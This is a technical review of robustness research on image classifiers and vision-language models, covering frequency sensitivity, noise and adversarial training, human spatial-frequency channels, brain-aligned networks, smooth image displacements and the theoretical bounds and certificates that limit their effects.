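Krishnamachari and colleagues found that perturbations from gradient attacks have spectra close to the gradient's own, as expected from how the attacks work. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had about equal strength at all frequencies, so most of their power was in fine detail. They found that those against an adversarially trained classifier were mostly low-frequency, like natural images.

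Yin and colleagues caution that such spectra also depend on how the attack constructs the perturbation, for example on whether it takes the sign of the gradient.

### Noise training, fog and contrast

Adding band-limited noise tests a model on many waves at once. Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to one range of frequencies, scaled it to a fixed magnitude and added it to CIFAR-10 images. With the narrowest low-frequency noise, the ordinary classifier had less than half the error rate of either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained one, but with high-frequency noise it did much worse than both.

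The narrowest band contained only waves with at most one cycle along each side of the image, and the noise had a root-mean-square size of a quarter of the pixel scale. Such noise is closer to strong tinting and shading than to a slight perturbation.

Yin and colleagues used the difference between low and high frequencies to explain a trade-off in corruption benchmarks. Noise training and adversarial training improve accuracy on corruptions that mostly change high frequencies (fine detail), but reduce it on fog and contrast changes, which mostly affect low frequencies. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over five corruption severities.

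| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |

The trade-off is clear for noise training, but for adversarial training it is clear only for fog. The adversarially trained classifier was already 9 points worse on clean images, and contrast changes lowered its score by another 10 points, compared with 14 for the ordinary classifier. Its lower score on contrast therefore does not show a special weakness to low-frequency changes. The benefits for blur were also uneven, as the motion blur figures show.

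To test the explanation across all the corruptions, Yin and colleagues calculated what share of each corruption's power was high-frequency. The models with a low-frequency bias gained most on the corruptions with the largest high-frequency share. But with their filter, a wave counts as high-frequency only if it has at least three cycles both across and down the image. Vertical stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel have no cycles from top to bottom, so they do not count as high-frequency.

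Another experiment shows that the spectrum alone explains little. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The heat map improved at low frequencies, but accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has a spatial structure that the noise lacks, and tolerance of the noise evidently did not carry over to fog.

Krishnamachari and colleagues changed the gradient's profile directly by adding a penalty during training. Their low-frequency version penalises the share of gradient power above a sixth of the image width, or 37 cycles for a 224-pixel image. They tested it on 25 ImageNet categories, with corruptions at the second of five severities. It scored 46.7% on fog and 46.6% on contrast, compared with 44.6% and 40.9% for an ordinary model and 13.7% and 18.5% for an adversarially trained one. If low-frequency sensitivity caused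 the adversarially trained model's weakness on these corruptions, the penalised model should have had it too.

With half the penalty, the model scored 43.5% on fog, slightly below the ordinary model, so the low-frequency bias probably made little difference there. Adversarial training must lower the fog score in some other way, such as by making the model ignore faint differences in brightness.

A model can also avoid the trade-off. AutoAugment trains a model on a varied mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those, and the model still scored 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast. It averaged 86% over all corruptions, compared with 77% for a model with ordinary training.

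### Removing a band

Adding noise to a frequency band shows whether the band can disrupt a model, while removing the band shows whether the model needs the information in it. The clearest removal test uses a low-pass filter with a sharp cutoff. Krishnamachari and colleagues removed everything above 7 cycles from 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, and the accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from 94.9% to 24.9%.

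The drop does not show that the task requires those frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a similar filter in front of it, which kept frequencies up to 7 cycles along each side, and the classifier scored 92.4%. The networks differed, and the second filter kept more of the diagonal waves, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 67 points. The ordinary classifier had learned to use fine detail and was trained only on images that contained it. A removal test cannot separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar images.

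Blur is a removal test that weakens high frequencies gradually, so its result can't be attributed to a single band. In corruption benchmarks, the severity level fixes the width of the blur but not the size of the perturbation, which depends on how much fine detail the image has. The same blur barely changes a photograph of clear sky but greatly changes one of gravel.

Noise training has had inconsistent effects on accuracy in blur tests. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, it raised accuracy on defocus blur from 50.2% to 52.9%. In Krishnamachari and colleagues' experiment with 25 categories, it lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 38.8%, while the penalty on high-frequency sensitivity raised it to 71.5%. The two studies used different amounts of noise, so neither noise-training result holds in general.

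### The frequencies people use

Researchers who study human vision use a method called critical-band masking, which came from research on hearing. They add noise to one frequency band at a time and increase it until people can no longer recognise what they see. If a little noise is enough to prevent recognition, people must be using information in that band.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied the method to 14 people and 76 neural networks. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixel values out of range. They then added noise at four strengths in each of seven octave-wide bands. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven.

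For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to these levels to find the centre and width of the frequency range that matters for recognition, which they call a channel. The human channel was one octave wide, as earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. Its centre is typically between 28 and 56 cycles per image, and later work treats that octave as the human band.

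The networks' channels were two to four times as wide as the human channel, so noise at frequencies that hardly affected people could disrupt the networks. Adversarial training made the networks more robust to attacks but widened their channels further. Among adversarially trained networks, the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variance in robustness.

These measurements are fairly coarse. Each noise level was twice the one before, and each person saw only about 31 images per condition. All bands had the same total noise power, although each octave has about four times as many waves as the one below it. The method therefore measures sensitivity per octave, while a heat map measures it per wave. Frequency is given in cycles per image, so the number of cycles across an object depends on how much of the image the object fills.

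### Brain-aligned networks and phase scrambling

Subramanian and colleagues suggested that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) investigated a related idea, that networks become more robust by using the human band. They started with networks that an earlier study had trained both to classify images and to match brain scans of people viewing images. Each network was matched to one of seven regions of the visual cortex, and those matched to later stages of visual processing resisted attacks better.

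Shao and colleagues estimated how much each network relied on each frequency band by attacking the network with projected gradient descent at 4/255 and measuring the spectrum of the successful perturbations. They compared the share of power in each band with that of an ordinary network and correlated the difference with the gain in robustness. They did this for seven brain-aligned networks and three controls trained on random or mismatched brain data.

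| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness (ρ) |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Changing the attack size or using an ℓ2 or one-step attack gave very similar spectra. But the correlations are not independent, because the shares add up to 100% and a network with less power in the top octave must have more elsewhere. Shao and colleagues tested six bands, and the result for 7 to 14 cycles (p = 0.033) would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests.

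The 2023 study found that adversarial training made networks more robust while moving their channels further from the human channel. Shao and colleagues also cite it as showing nearly the opposite, that robustness rises as networks concentrate on the human band.

A correlation cannot show whether using a band makes a network robust, so Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour particular bands. They did this by scrambling phase, which keeps each wave's strength but mixes its phase, φ, with a random one, φ_r:

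$$\varphi' = \angle\big(M e^{i\varphi} + (1-M)e^{i\varphi_r}\big)$$

The symbol ∠ means the angle of the complex number that follows. The mask M is 1 in the band to be preserved and falls towards 0 elsewhere. The scrambled image has the same power spectrum as the original, except for changes caused by a final correction of pixels outside the valid range. However, edges and shapes survive only in the preserved band.

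Filtering removes the information in other bands, while scrambling makes those bands misleading, which more strongly discourages a network from using them. Shao and colleagues also trained networks on filtered images, but this shifted the perturbation spectra less precisely and did not improve robustness.

The published formula for the human-band mask appears to contain an error. It sets the centre at 4.5 octaves and defines octaves as log₂ of the frequency, which puts the centre at 22.6 cycles, below the human band. Subramanian and colleagues count octaves from 1.75 cycles, which would put the centre at 39.6 cycles, the middle of the band. The trained networks shifted towards the intended band, so the code probably used the right centre.

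Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 50 ImageNet categories, usually replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with scrambled ones. They trained five networks for each condition and measured accuracy under attack at seven budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255. The more strongly the training favoured the human band, the less robust the networks became. Favouring low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly.

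The networks trained towards the human band may have been less robust because they learned not to use low frequencies, rather than because of the human band itself. Preserving only that band means scrambling everything below it, including frequencies under 3.5 cycles. In a separate experiment, scrambling only those lowest frequencies reduced robustness more than scrambling only the human band.

Shao and colleagues also trained networks to favour both the human band and the lowest frequencies, and these too were less robust than ordinary networks. But each scrambled image preserved only one of the two, so none showed how the bands fit together. Preserving both bands in the same images would be a better test.

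One of the low-frequency conditions comes close to this. Its mask follows a Gaussian blur of σ = 1.5 pixels, so it leaves low frequencies almost intact and falls to 0.50 at 28 cycles and 0.06 at 56. This condition was among those that matched or slightly exceeded ordinary training. Preserving part of the human band is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when low frequencies remain intact.

To compare low-frequency training with brain alignment, Shao and colleagues trained more networks under conditions similar to those used for the brain-aligned ones. One network, trained with masks of several widths, shifted towards low frequencies up to four times as much as the brain-aligned networks, but it was only about as robust as the network aligned to the lateral occipital region (LO), which had hardly shifted. Another, trained to favour only the lowest frequencies, shifted about twice as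 much as the brain-aligned networks and was no more robust than any of them.

This is good evidence that brain alignment does not work mainly by shifting networks to low frequencies. However, "modest" may understate how well the best low-frequency network did. LO is the sixth of the seven regions the paper lists, and robustness generally rises in that order. If it rises at every step, this network matched or beat six of the seven brain-aligned ones. Its training was also stronger than in most other conditions, with scrambled versions replacing 80% of the images.

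Finally, Shao and colleagues compared how the networks and the brain represent similarities between images. Favouring a frequency band made the networks little or no more brain-like, even when their perturbation spectra resembled those of the brain-aligned networks. The researchers suggest that alignment changes how networks organise images, and that the change in spectrum is a by-product. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one small architecture, and the brain comparison uses only one person's scans.

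### Features and answers in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can give the same answer even after their features have drifted. In tests by Wani and colleagues, misleading text moved the features of Qwen3-VL-2B by 78% of the distance between unrelated images, but moved those of Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family, by only 18%. Yet the text changed the answer about equally often, in 19% of trials for Qwen and 20% for Gemma. Feature drift is therefore a poor guide to how often answers change, even after dividing by the distance between images.

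Wani and colleagues also measured smoothness inside the vision-language models, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a vision token. They calculated the Dirichlet energy of the tokens in the same way as for pixels, so it rises when neighbouring tokens become less alike. In the Qwen model, on average, shifting the image sideways raised the energy by 10, adding text lowered it by 34, and rotating the image by 30° lowered it by 73. These changes varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 60 to 100.

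Wani and colleagues report larger energy changes when the answer also changed, but the difference is small. For rotation it is reversed, with an average of −67 when the answer changed and −73 overall. Correlations between energy change and feature drift were at most 0.15 in the examples they give.

Results for Gemma 3 on another benchmark show the limits of this measure more clearly. The 4B and 12B versions had almost identical energy changes, presumably because they use the same vision encoder. But misleading text changed 20% of the 4B model's answers and 32% of the 12B model's. The difference must come from how the rest of the model uses the tokens.

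To test individual frequency bands, Wani and colleagues added random noise to 400 images from SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions. The noise contained low frequencies, high frequencies or all frequencies, at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255. They report that about half of the answers changed in every case and conclude that the model depends on the whole spectrum.

It is hard to believe that such faint noise changed 50% of answers. In the paper's main experiment with the same model and benchmark, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels changed 6.2% of answers. Gaussian noise changed 2.9% of answers on 100 images from another dataset. Random guessing among four options would change 75% of answers.

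The paper doesn't explain the gap or report a test with no noise. The noise experiment may have scored answers differently, or a processing step may have altered the images before any noise was added. Either would give all three kinds of noise similar rates, whatever the model's sensitivity. Running the same code with the noise set to zero would settle the question. Until then, the result is not evidence that the bands matter equally.

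Wani and colleagues also removed frequency bands and recorded the lowest cutoff at which the model's answer changed. When they removed the frequencies above the cutoff, answers changed at low cutoffs, which they interpret as sensitivity to losing high frequencies. But a low cutoff for this filter removes nearly the whole image, so changed answers are unsurprising. The highest cutoff at which the answer changes would show how much fine detail the model needs.

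The attacks at 8/255 changed 95.3% of answers with no frequency limit, 95.5% when limited to low frequencies and 94.8% when limited to high ones. They clearly worked in both bands, even if half of the answers would have changed anyway. But the rates are too close to 100% to show which band is more vulnerable, which a test with a smaller budget could show.

### Sensitivity, reliance and robustness

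The probes measure three quantities that need not agree. Sensitivity is how strongly a model responds to a given change in a band. Reliance is how much its performance depends on the information the band normally carries. Robustness is how large a perturbation must be to make the model's answer wrong.

A classifier can be more sensitive to one frequency band even though another contributes more to its score. Suppose a classifier computes the score a + 4b, where a is the strength of a coarse pattern and b that of a fine one, and a positive score is correct. Natural images have much less power at high frequencies, so take an image with a = 10 and b = 0.5. Its score is 10 + 2 = 12.

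The fine pattern accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the gradient's power, so the classifier is far more sensitive to it than to the coarse pattern. But the classifier relies more on the coarse pattern, which provides 10 of the score's 12 points. Removing either pattern leaves the score positive, so a test that only checks whether removal changes the classifier's answer would show no reliance on either.

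The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero has an ℓ2 size of 12/√17, about 2.9. Halving the image's contrast halves that size but doesn't change the gradient or its spectrum. A sensitivity profile alone therefore cannot show how robust a model is.

Real networks show similar differences. The gradients of adversarially trained ImageNet models have most of their power at low frequencies, yet one such model relied on fine detail almost as much as an ordinary model did. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed everything above 20 cycles from images in their 25 categories, the adversarially trained model's score fell from 81.8% to 54.3%, and the ordinary model's from 84.6% to 54.2%.

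Shao and colleagues infer "reliance" from the perturbations that attacks find, so their measure is closer to sensitivity. Their correlations show that the more robust brain-aligned networks had a larger share of their sensitivity in the human band. To show that those networks need the information in that band, one would have to remove or scramble it in the test images and measure the loss of accuracy. Showing that they are robust there would require attacks confined to that band, at a fixed perturbation budget.

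## Smooth displacements of the image

A displacement moves the content of an image, as when a camera shifts slightly or two people write the same digit with different curves. The tests described so far instead add something to the image or remove something from it. As before, τ is the displacement field and x(s − τ(s)) is the displaced image.

### A displacement as an added perturbation

Subtracting the original image from the displaced one gives an ordinary perturbation δ. If the displacement is short compared with the detail in the image, the result is roughly

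$$\delta(s) \approx -\tau(s)\cdot\nabla x(s)$$

where ∇x is the rate at which brightness changes with position. Even if τ is perfectly smooth, δ is about as rough as ∇x. It is zero in flat areas and large along edges.

If a 224×224 colour image has a black left half and a white right half, shifting it one pixel to the right changes one column of 224 pixels from white to black in all three channels. The ℓ2 size of δ is therefore √672, or about 26, more than twice that of the uniform brightening by 8/255. The normalised roughness of δ at σ = 1 is about 0.5, the same as for 56-cycle stripes.

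Shifting an image sideways by one pixel and subtracting the original gives δ, the differences between horizontal neighbours. This subtraction weakens low-frequency waves and strengthens high-frequency ones, which is why δ is so rough. The power of each wave in δ is its power in the image times the Dirichlet weight, which is 0.013 at 4 cycles per image, 2 at 56 and 4 at 112. If the image has 200 times as much power at 4 cycles as at 56, δ has only about 1.3 times as much.

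Even a small shift of the image can change its pixel values by a large ℓp norm, so *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) limits the displacement field instead of the change in pixel values.

### Displacement and distortion

The largest distance that any point moves is ‖τ‖∞. The gradient, ∇τ, is the rate at which the displacement changes from one point to the next. It has no unit. A gradient of 0.1 means that two points ten pixels apart move about one pixel relative to each other.

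The gradient of the displacement τ measures distortion. Shifting the whole image by 20 pixels gives a large maximum displacement ‖τ‖∞, but the gradient is zero and the shift keeps every shape unchanged. Stretching a 224-pixel image by about 2% from its left edge moves the right edge by 4.5 pixels, with a gradient of 0.02. If neighbouring pixels move half a pixel in opposite directions, the maximum displacement is 0.5 pixels, but the gradient is 1 and the image looks ragged.

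The gradient measures departure from a uniform shift, so it is also nonzero for rotations. Rotating an image by 10° gives a gradient of about 0.17 everywhere, although no shape in the image changes.

### Random smooth displacements

To test typical displacements, Petrini and colleagues needed a way to draw smooth fields at random. They fixed the average squared gradient and chose the probability distribution with the highest entropy, which adds as little further structure as possible. The horizontal part of the field is then

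$$\tau_u(u,v) = \sum_{i^2+j^2\le c^2} C_{ij}\,\sin(i\pi u)\,\sin(j\pi v)$$

and the vertical part has the same form with its own coefficients. Here u and v run from 0 to 1 across the image, and the sines keep its border in place. Each C_ij comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). Finer waves get smaller coefficients, so every wave contributes equally to the squared gradient on average.

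The "temperature" T sets the amplitude, and the cutoff c sets the finest wave. For large c, the squared gradient is about (π³/8)c²T, and the typical displacement d, in pixels on an n-pixel image, follows

$$d^2 \approx \frac{\pi}{4}\,n^2\,T\ln c$$

Doubling c at the same T therefore quadruples the squared gradient but barely increases the displacement.

If T is too high, the field folds the image, so that one part of the original appears in several places. In one dimension, s − τ(s) has to keep increasing with s, so the gradient of τ has to stay below 1. In two dimensions, Petrini and colleagues require that a small step in any direction in the displaced image corresponds to a step in the original with no backward component, which is slightly stricter than necessary to prevent folding. They found that a field typically reaches this limit at about T = 4/(π³c² ln c).

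Together, the two formulas require the typical displacement to stay below about n/(πc) pixels. For a 32-pixel image, the limit is roughly 3.4 pixels at c = 3 and 0.7 at c = 15. Petrini and colleagues used both cutoffs on CIFAR-10 with a standard displacement of one pixel, so most of their c = 15 fields probably violated the no-folding condition somewhere. Their main results use c = 3, which leaves only four waves in each component of the field, the finest with one cycle across the image.

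Blur becomes a problem when displacements are very small. Displaced points fall between pixels, and bilinear interpolation, the usual way to estimate their values, averages the nearest pixels. For a sideways shift of half a pixel, this multiplies the amplitude of a wave of f cycles per pixel by cos(πf). In a 224-pixel image, 56-cycle stripes keep 71% of their amplitude, and 112-cycle stripes vanish. A test with tiny displacements therefore partly measures tolerance of blur. Petrini and colleagues found that their results depended on the interpolation method at small displacements but no longer did at about one pixel.

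### Relative stability and test error

Petrini and colleagues compared a network's response to displacement with its response to noise of the same ℓ2 size:

$$R_f = \frac{\big\langle \|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle \|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}$$

Here τx is the displaced image, f(x) is the network's output, and η is random noise whose ℓ2 norm equals the average ℓ2 norm of τx − x. They mostly computed the angle brackets as medians. A value of 1 means the displacement changes the output as much as the noise does, and a lower value means it changes the output less.

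Before training, R_f was about 1 for every architecture tested. After training, it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of modern convolutional networks, on four datasets including ImageNet. It rose above 1 for fully connected networks, whose structure does not encode which pixels are neighbours. LeNet, an early convolutional network, reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

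Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was close to 0.2√R_f. An R_f of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an error of about 2%, and quadrupling R_f doubles the error. The correlation between log R_f and the log of the test error was 0.97. The table gives the correlations of R_f with test error for this and four other datasets, along with separate results for the responses to displacement and noise.

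| Dataset | Displacement response | Noise response | R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The relation is clearly weaker outside CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. On SVHN, the response to displacement alone predicted the error better than R_f did. The Tiny ImageNet figure may be low partly because the simplest networks failed to train on it, which left a narrower range of architectures to compare.

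The negative correlations matter when R_f is used as a robustness score, because more accurate networks responded more strongly to noise, which lowers R_f without making the network any more tolerant of displacement. With larger training sets, the response to noise also grew in every case, while the response to displacement grew in some cases and shrank in others. A robustness test should therefore report the numerator and denominator of R_f separately.

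Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate network's output must change steeply near the boundaries between classes, and that a network that can ignore displacements needs fewer examples to learn where those changes belong. They illustrate this with artificial data in which the label depends on only one of 30 coordinates. As the number of training examples P grows, a small network's weights on the irrelevant coordinates shrink as 1/√P, so R_f shrinks as 1/P. ResNets followed this pattern over part of the range, but EfficientNets did not clearly follow it.

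The comparison with noise does not control for frequency. Random noise has equal power at every frequency, while the perturbation from a displacement follows the edges in the image and usually has relatively more power at low frequencies. The Fourier heat maps showed that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are most sensitive to high frequencies, so some of the fall in R_f during training could come from growing sensitivity to high frequencies. A useful control would be noise with the same power spectrum as τx − x but with random phases.

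The correlation also doesn't show that lowering R_f makes a network more accurate. Training on displaced images had only a small effect on R_f. The displacements tested were typical ones, and a search for the most harmful smooth field could rank the networks differently.

### Mallat's bound for scattering transforms

A different approach is to design features that provably tolerate displacement. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) starts from the strengths of an image's Fourier waves. A shift changes only the waves' positions, so their strengths stay the same. But at high frequencies these strengths are very sensitive to distortion. Enlarging an image by 1% moves a wave from 4 cycles to 3.96, which hardly matters, but moves another from 100 cycles to 99. If the second wave fills the image, its peak in the spectrum is about one cycle wide, so the old and new peaks barely overlap.

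Wavelets avoid this problem. A wavelet is a short packet of waves that responds to a band of frequencies, and the band's width is proportional to the band's centre frequency. The response of a wavelet that covers 64 to 128 cycles hardly changes when a frequency moves from 100 to 99. Mallat's scattering transform filters the image with wavelets of several sizes and directions, takes the absolute value of each result, and averages it over a window about 2^J pixels wide. The averaging loses detail, so the transform also applies the wavelets to the absolute values before averaging, and repeats this several times.

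Write S for the transform with fewer than m rounds of filtering. Mallat proved that if the gradient of τ is at most ½ everywhere, then

$$\|S(\tau x)-S(x)\| \le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(\frac{\|\tau\|_\infty}{2^{J}} + \|\nabla\tau\|_\infty \max\!\Big(\log\frac{\|\Delta\tau\|_\infty}{\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty},\,1\Big) + \|H\tau\|_\infty\right)$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- C is a constant that does not depend on the image or the displacement, and ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 size of the image. In practice m = 4 is enough, because further rounds of filtering contain negligible power.
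- ‖τ‖∞/2^J compares the largest displacement with the averaging window. For a shift of 2 pixels and a window of 32, it is 1/16. Doubling the window halves it.
- ‖∇τ‖∞ is the largest gradient, so this is the cost of distortion. It is zero for a uniform shift, however long.
- ‖Δτ‖∞ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. Dividing it by the gradient gives roughly the distance over which that difference builds up, and the logarithm makes its effect small.
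- ‖Hτ‖∞ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. It is zero for stretching and rotation, which have the same gradient everywhere, and positive for fields that bend.

With a wide enough window, the first term becomes negligible, leaving only the distortion terms. The features then barely respond to a large uniform shift, but they can still respond to a small displacement that varies abruptly across the image.

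In *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015) argue that the proof needs a gradient of at most ¼ for images, not ½. They also criticize the bound for becoming infinite as the window grows. This is true of the version they quote, which has J in place of the logarithm, but not of the version above.

Mallat's theorem guarantees that C exists without giving its value. It therefore describes how the change in features grows with τ, but not how large the change is for a particular photograph.

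*On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends this kind of stability from ℓ2 to other norms with exponents 1 < q ≤ 2. Whether it also holds for q = 1 remains open, though the paper describes this as unlikely.

### The two-step argument

Wiatowski and Bölcskei wanted a result for networks with almost any filters, including learned ones. Their argument has two steps, and only the first involves the network. It requires that the features Φ never move two images further apart:

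$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(z)\| \le \|x-z\|$$

Setting z to the displaced image τx shows that the features move no further than the image itself does. The second step limits that distance. For an image with no frequencies above R,

$$\|\tau x - x\| \le C\,R\,\|\tau\|_\infty\,\|x\|$$

as long as the gradient of τ is at most ¼. The bound on the features follows directly, and it grows in proportion to both the displacement and the bandwidth R.

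The proportionality can be seen in a single wave. Shifting a wave of f cycles per pixel by t pixels gives a perturbation 2|sin(πft)| times as strong as the wave, and this factor is at most 2πft. For a uniform shift, C can therefore be 2π, with R in cycles per pixel.

If a 224-pixel-wide image contains no frequencies above 4 cycles per image width, a one-pixel shift changes it by at most 11% of its ℓ2 norm. If it uses the full range up to 112 cycles, the bound rises to 314%. Two images of equal ℓ2 norm cannot differ by more than 200% of that norm, so the bound is useless in that case. Wiatowski and Bölcskei acknowledge that the bound has little value for natural images, because sharp edges give them a large or unlimited bandwidth.

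The two bounds also treat uniform shifts differently. A uniform shift adds almost nothing to Mallat's bound when the window is wide, but it counts in full in the two-step bound, where the gradient appears only in a condition for the bound to hold.

Wiatowski and Bölcskei have a separate result for shifts that depends on pooling. Pooling combines or skips neighbouring values, so each layer is smaller than the one before. If three layers each halve the resolution, an 8-pixel shift of the image moves the features in the third layer by one position. The limit on how much a shift can change the features shrinks in the same proportion, so deeper layers are less sensitive to shifts.

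### A shifted edge

Grohs, Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions*, replaced the band-limited images with "cartoon" images. These consist of smoothly shaded regions with sharp, curved edges between them. The first step of the argument stays the same, and the second becomes

$$\|\tau x - x\| \le C_K\,\|\tau\|_\infty^{1/2}$$

where C_K depends on the length and contrast of the edges and on how steep the shading is. For images without edges, the exponent is 1 instead of ½.

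The square root comes from how ℓ2 size adds up changes. If a white bar on black, with brightness 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, is shifted right by s, the original and shifted images differ by 1 on a strip of width s at each edge and agree everywhere else. The squared difference adds up to 2s, so the ℓ2 size is √(2s). Shifting further widens the strips, but the difference within them stays at 1.

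With s = 0.08, the size is 0.40. Halving the shift to 0.04 reduces the size only to 0.28, and halving it again to 0.02 reduces the size to 0.20. A tenfold reduction in size therefore takes a hundredfold reduction in the shift, whereas under a proportional bound, reducing the displacement tenfold is enough to reduce the error tenfold. As Grohs and colleagues point out, the bar also proves that no bound for this class of images can have an exponent above ½.

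Real edges have some width, and their width determines which rule applies. The table compares a sharp edge with one that rises evenly over 4 pixels. It gives the ℓ2 size of the change along one row, for one edge and one colour channel.

| Shift, in pixels | Sharp edge | Edge 4 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.83 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

For the wide edge, halving the shift from 2 pixels to 1 nearly halves the change in the image. When the shift is well above the edge's width, the wide edge behaves like a sharp one. On a pixel grid, shifts below one pixel produce a proportional change even for a sharp edge, because bilinear interpolation turns a half-pixel shift into a change of half the contrast in a single pixel.

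The square-root rule also has an upper limit. Once the bar has moved by its own width, its old and new positions no longer overlap, and moving it further does not increase the difference between the images. Fine lines reach this point after a pixel or two, and large objects only after many. Natural images contain edges and objects at all scales, so a photograph can have some parts in each regime at the same displacement.

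Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues (2016), in *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction*, proved a version with an explicit constant for sampled signals, such as one row of pixels. For a row of N pixels, the bound is 4K√N‖τ‖∞^½, where K limits the contrast at the edges and the steepness of the shading, and τ is the displacement as a fraction of the row's length. For a displacement of d pixels, N cancels and the bound becomes 4K√d. For a bar of full contrast, K = 1 and the actual change is √(2d), so the bound is about 2.8 times the actual change.

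This bound has no condition on the gradient of τ, so it also applies to displacement fields that are not smooth, such as one where each pixel takes its value from a random position up to d pixels away.

### Trained networks

The two-step argument covers a trained network only if B and BL²P² are both at most 1 in every layer. Here B is the maximum, over all frequencies, of the filters' combined squared gain, and L and P are the largest factors by which the activation function and the pooling, respectively, can increase distances.

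The activation and pooling are rarely the problem. Wiatowski and colleagues give P = 1 for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, they give L = 2 to allow for complex numbers, but L is 1 for real numbers. The filters are more likely to be a problem because their gains add up. If 64 filters each pass a certain wave at full strength, B is at least 64.

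Wiatowski and Bölcskei call the condition easy to meet, since dividing the filters by a constant is enough. For B = 64, the constant is 8. In a ReLU network without offsets, dividing the filters in three such layers by 8 makes the final features of every image 512 times smaller. The change caused by a displacement and the distances between different images' features both shrink by this factor, so the normalised network meets the condition without being any more tolerant of displacement.

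Grohs and colleagues note that the bound also holds for the identity, which returns the image unchanged as its features, so the bound can't show that a network has learned to ignore displacements. In this argument, a displacement matters only through the ℓ2 size of the change it makes to the image, so noise of the same size gets the same limit.

The measurements by Petrini and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Untrained networks already have the layered structure that the theory describes, yet displacement changed their outputs about as much as equally large noise did. Networks became more tolerant of displacement than of noise only with training, and only in some architectures. Mallat's bound distinguishes smooth displacements from other perturbations, but its proof relies on fixed wavelets, and learned filters need not share their properties.

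### Certificates for displacements

Another way to get a guarantee for a trained network is to certify it image by image. A certificate is a proof that no displacement in a stated set changes the network's prediction for a given image. The set should be limited to smooth displacements, since a field that moves each pixel independently can make an image look ragged even when no pixel moves farther than one pixel.

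Ruoss and colleagues let each pixel move at most a distance d and let the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ in each coordinate. The limit on neighbouring pixels is a pixel-grid version of a limit on the displacement's gradient, and a uniform shift meets it even at γ = 0. The second limit has an effect only if γ is below 2d, because the displacements of two pixels that each move at most d can't differ by more than 2d.

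Their method first finds the range of values that each pixel can take if it moves by at most d, then passes these ranges through the network to check whether the correct answer always scores highest. The ranges alone allow impossible images, in which neighbouring pixels take extreme values that would require them to move in very different directions. To exclude these, the method bounds each pixel's value by a linear function of its displacement and applies the limit γ to the displacements.

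They work through a network with two input pixels, with d = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. In the harder version of the example, the correct answer's lead is at least

$$0.25 + 0.5\,w - 0.25\,v$$

where v and w are the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. If these are independent, the worst case is w = −0.5 and v = 0.5, which gives −0.125 and proves nothing. With the smoothness limit, w can be at most 0.25 below v. The worst case is then w = −0.5 and v = −0.25, and the lead is at least 0.0625, so the answer is certain.

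This method cannot handle rotations, and Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods for them. One reason they give is that points far from the centre move a long way. For a 10° turn, the corner of a 28-pixel image moves about 3.3 pixels. A rotation's displacement field is linear, so the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by the same amount everywhere, at most 0.17 pixels in each coordinate for 10°. The field therefore has no singularity at the centre of rotation, although they give this as another reason.

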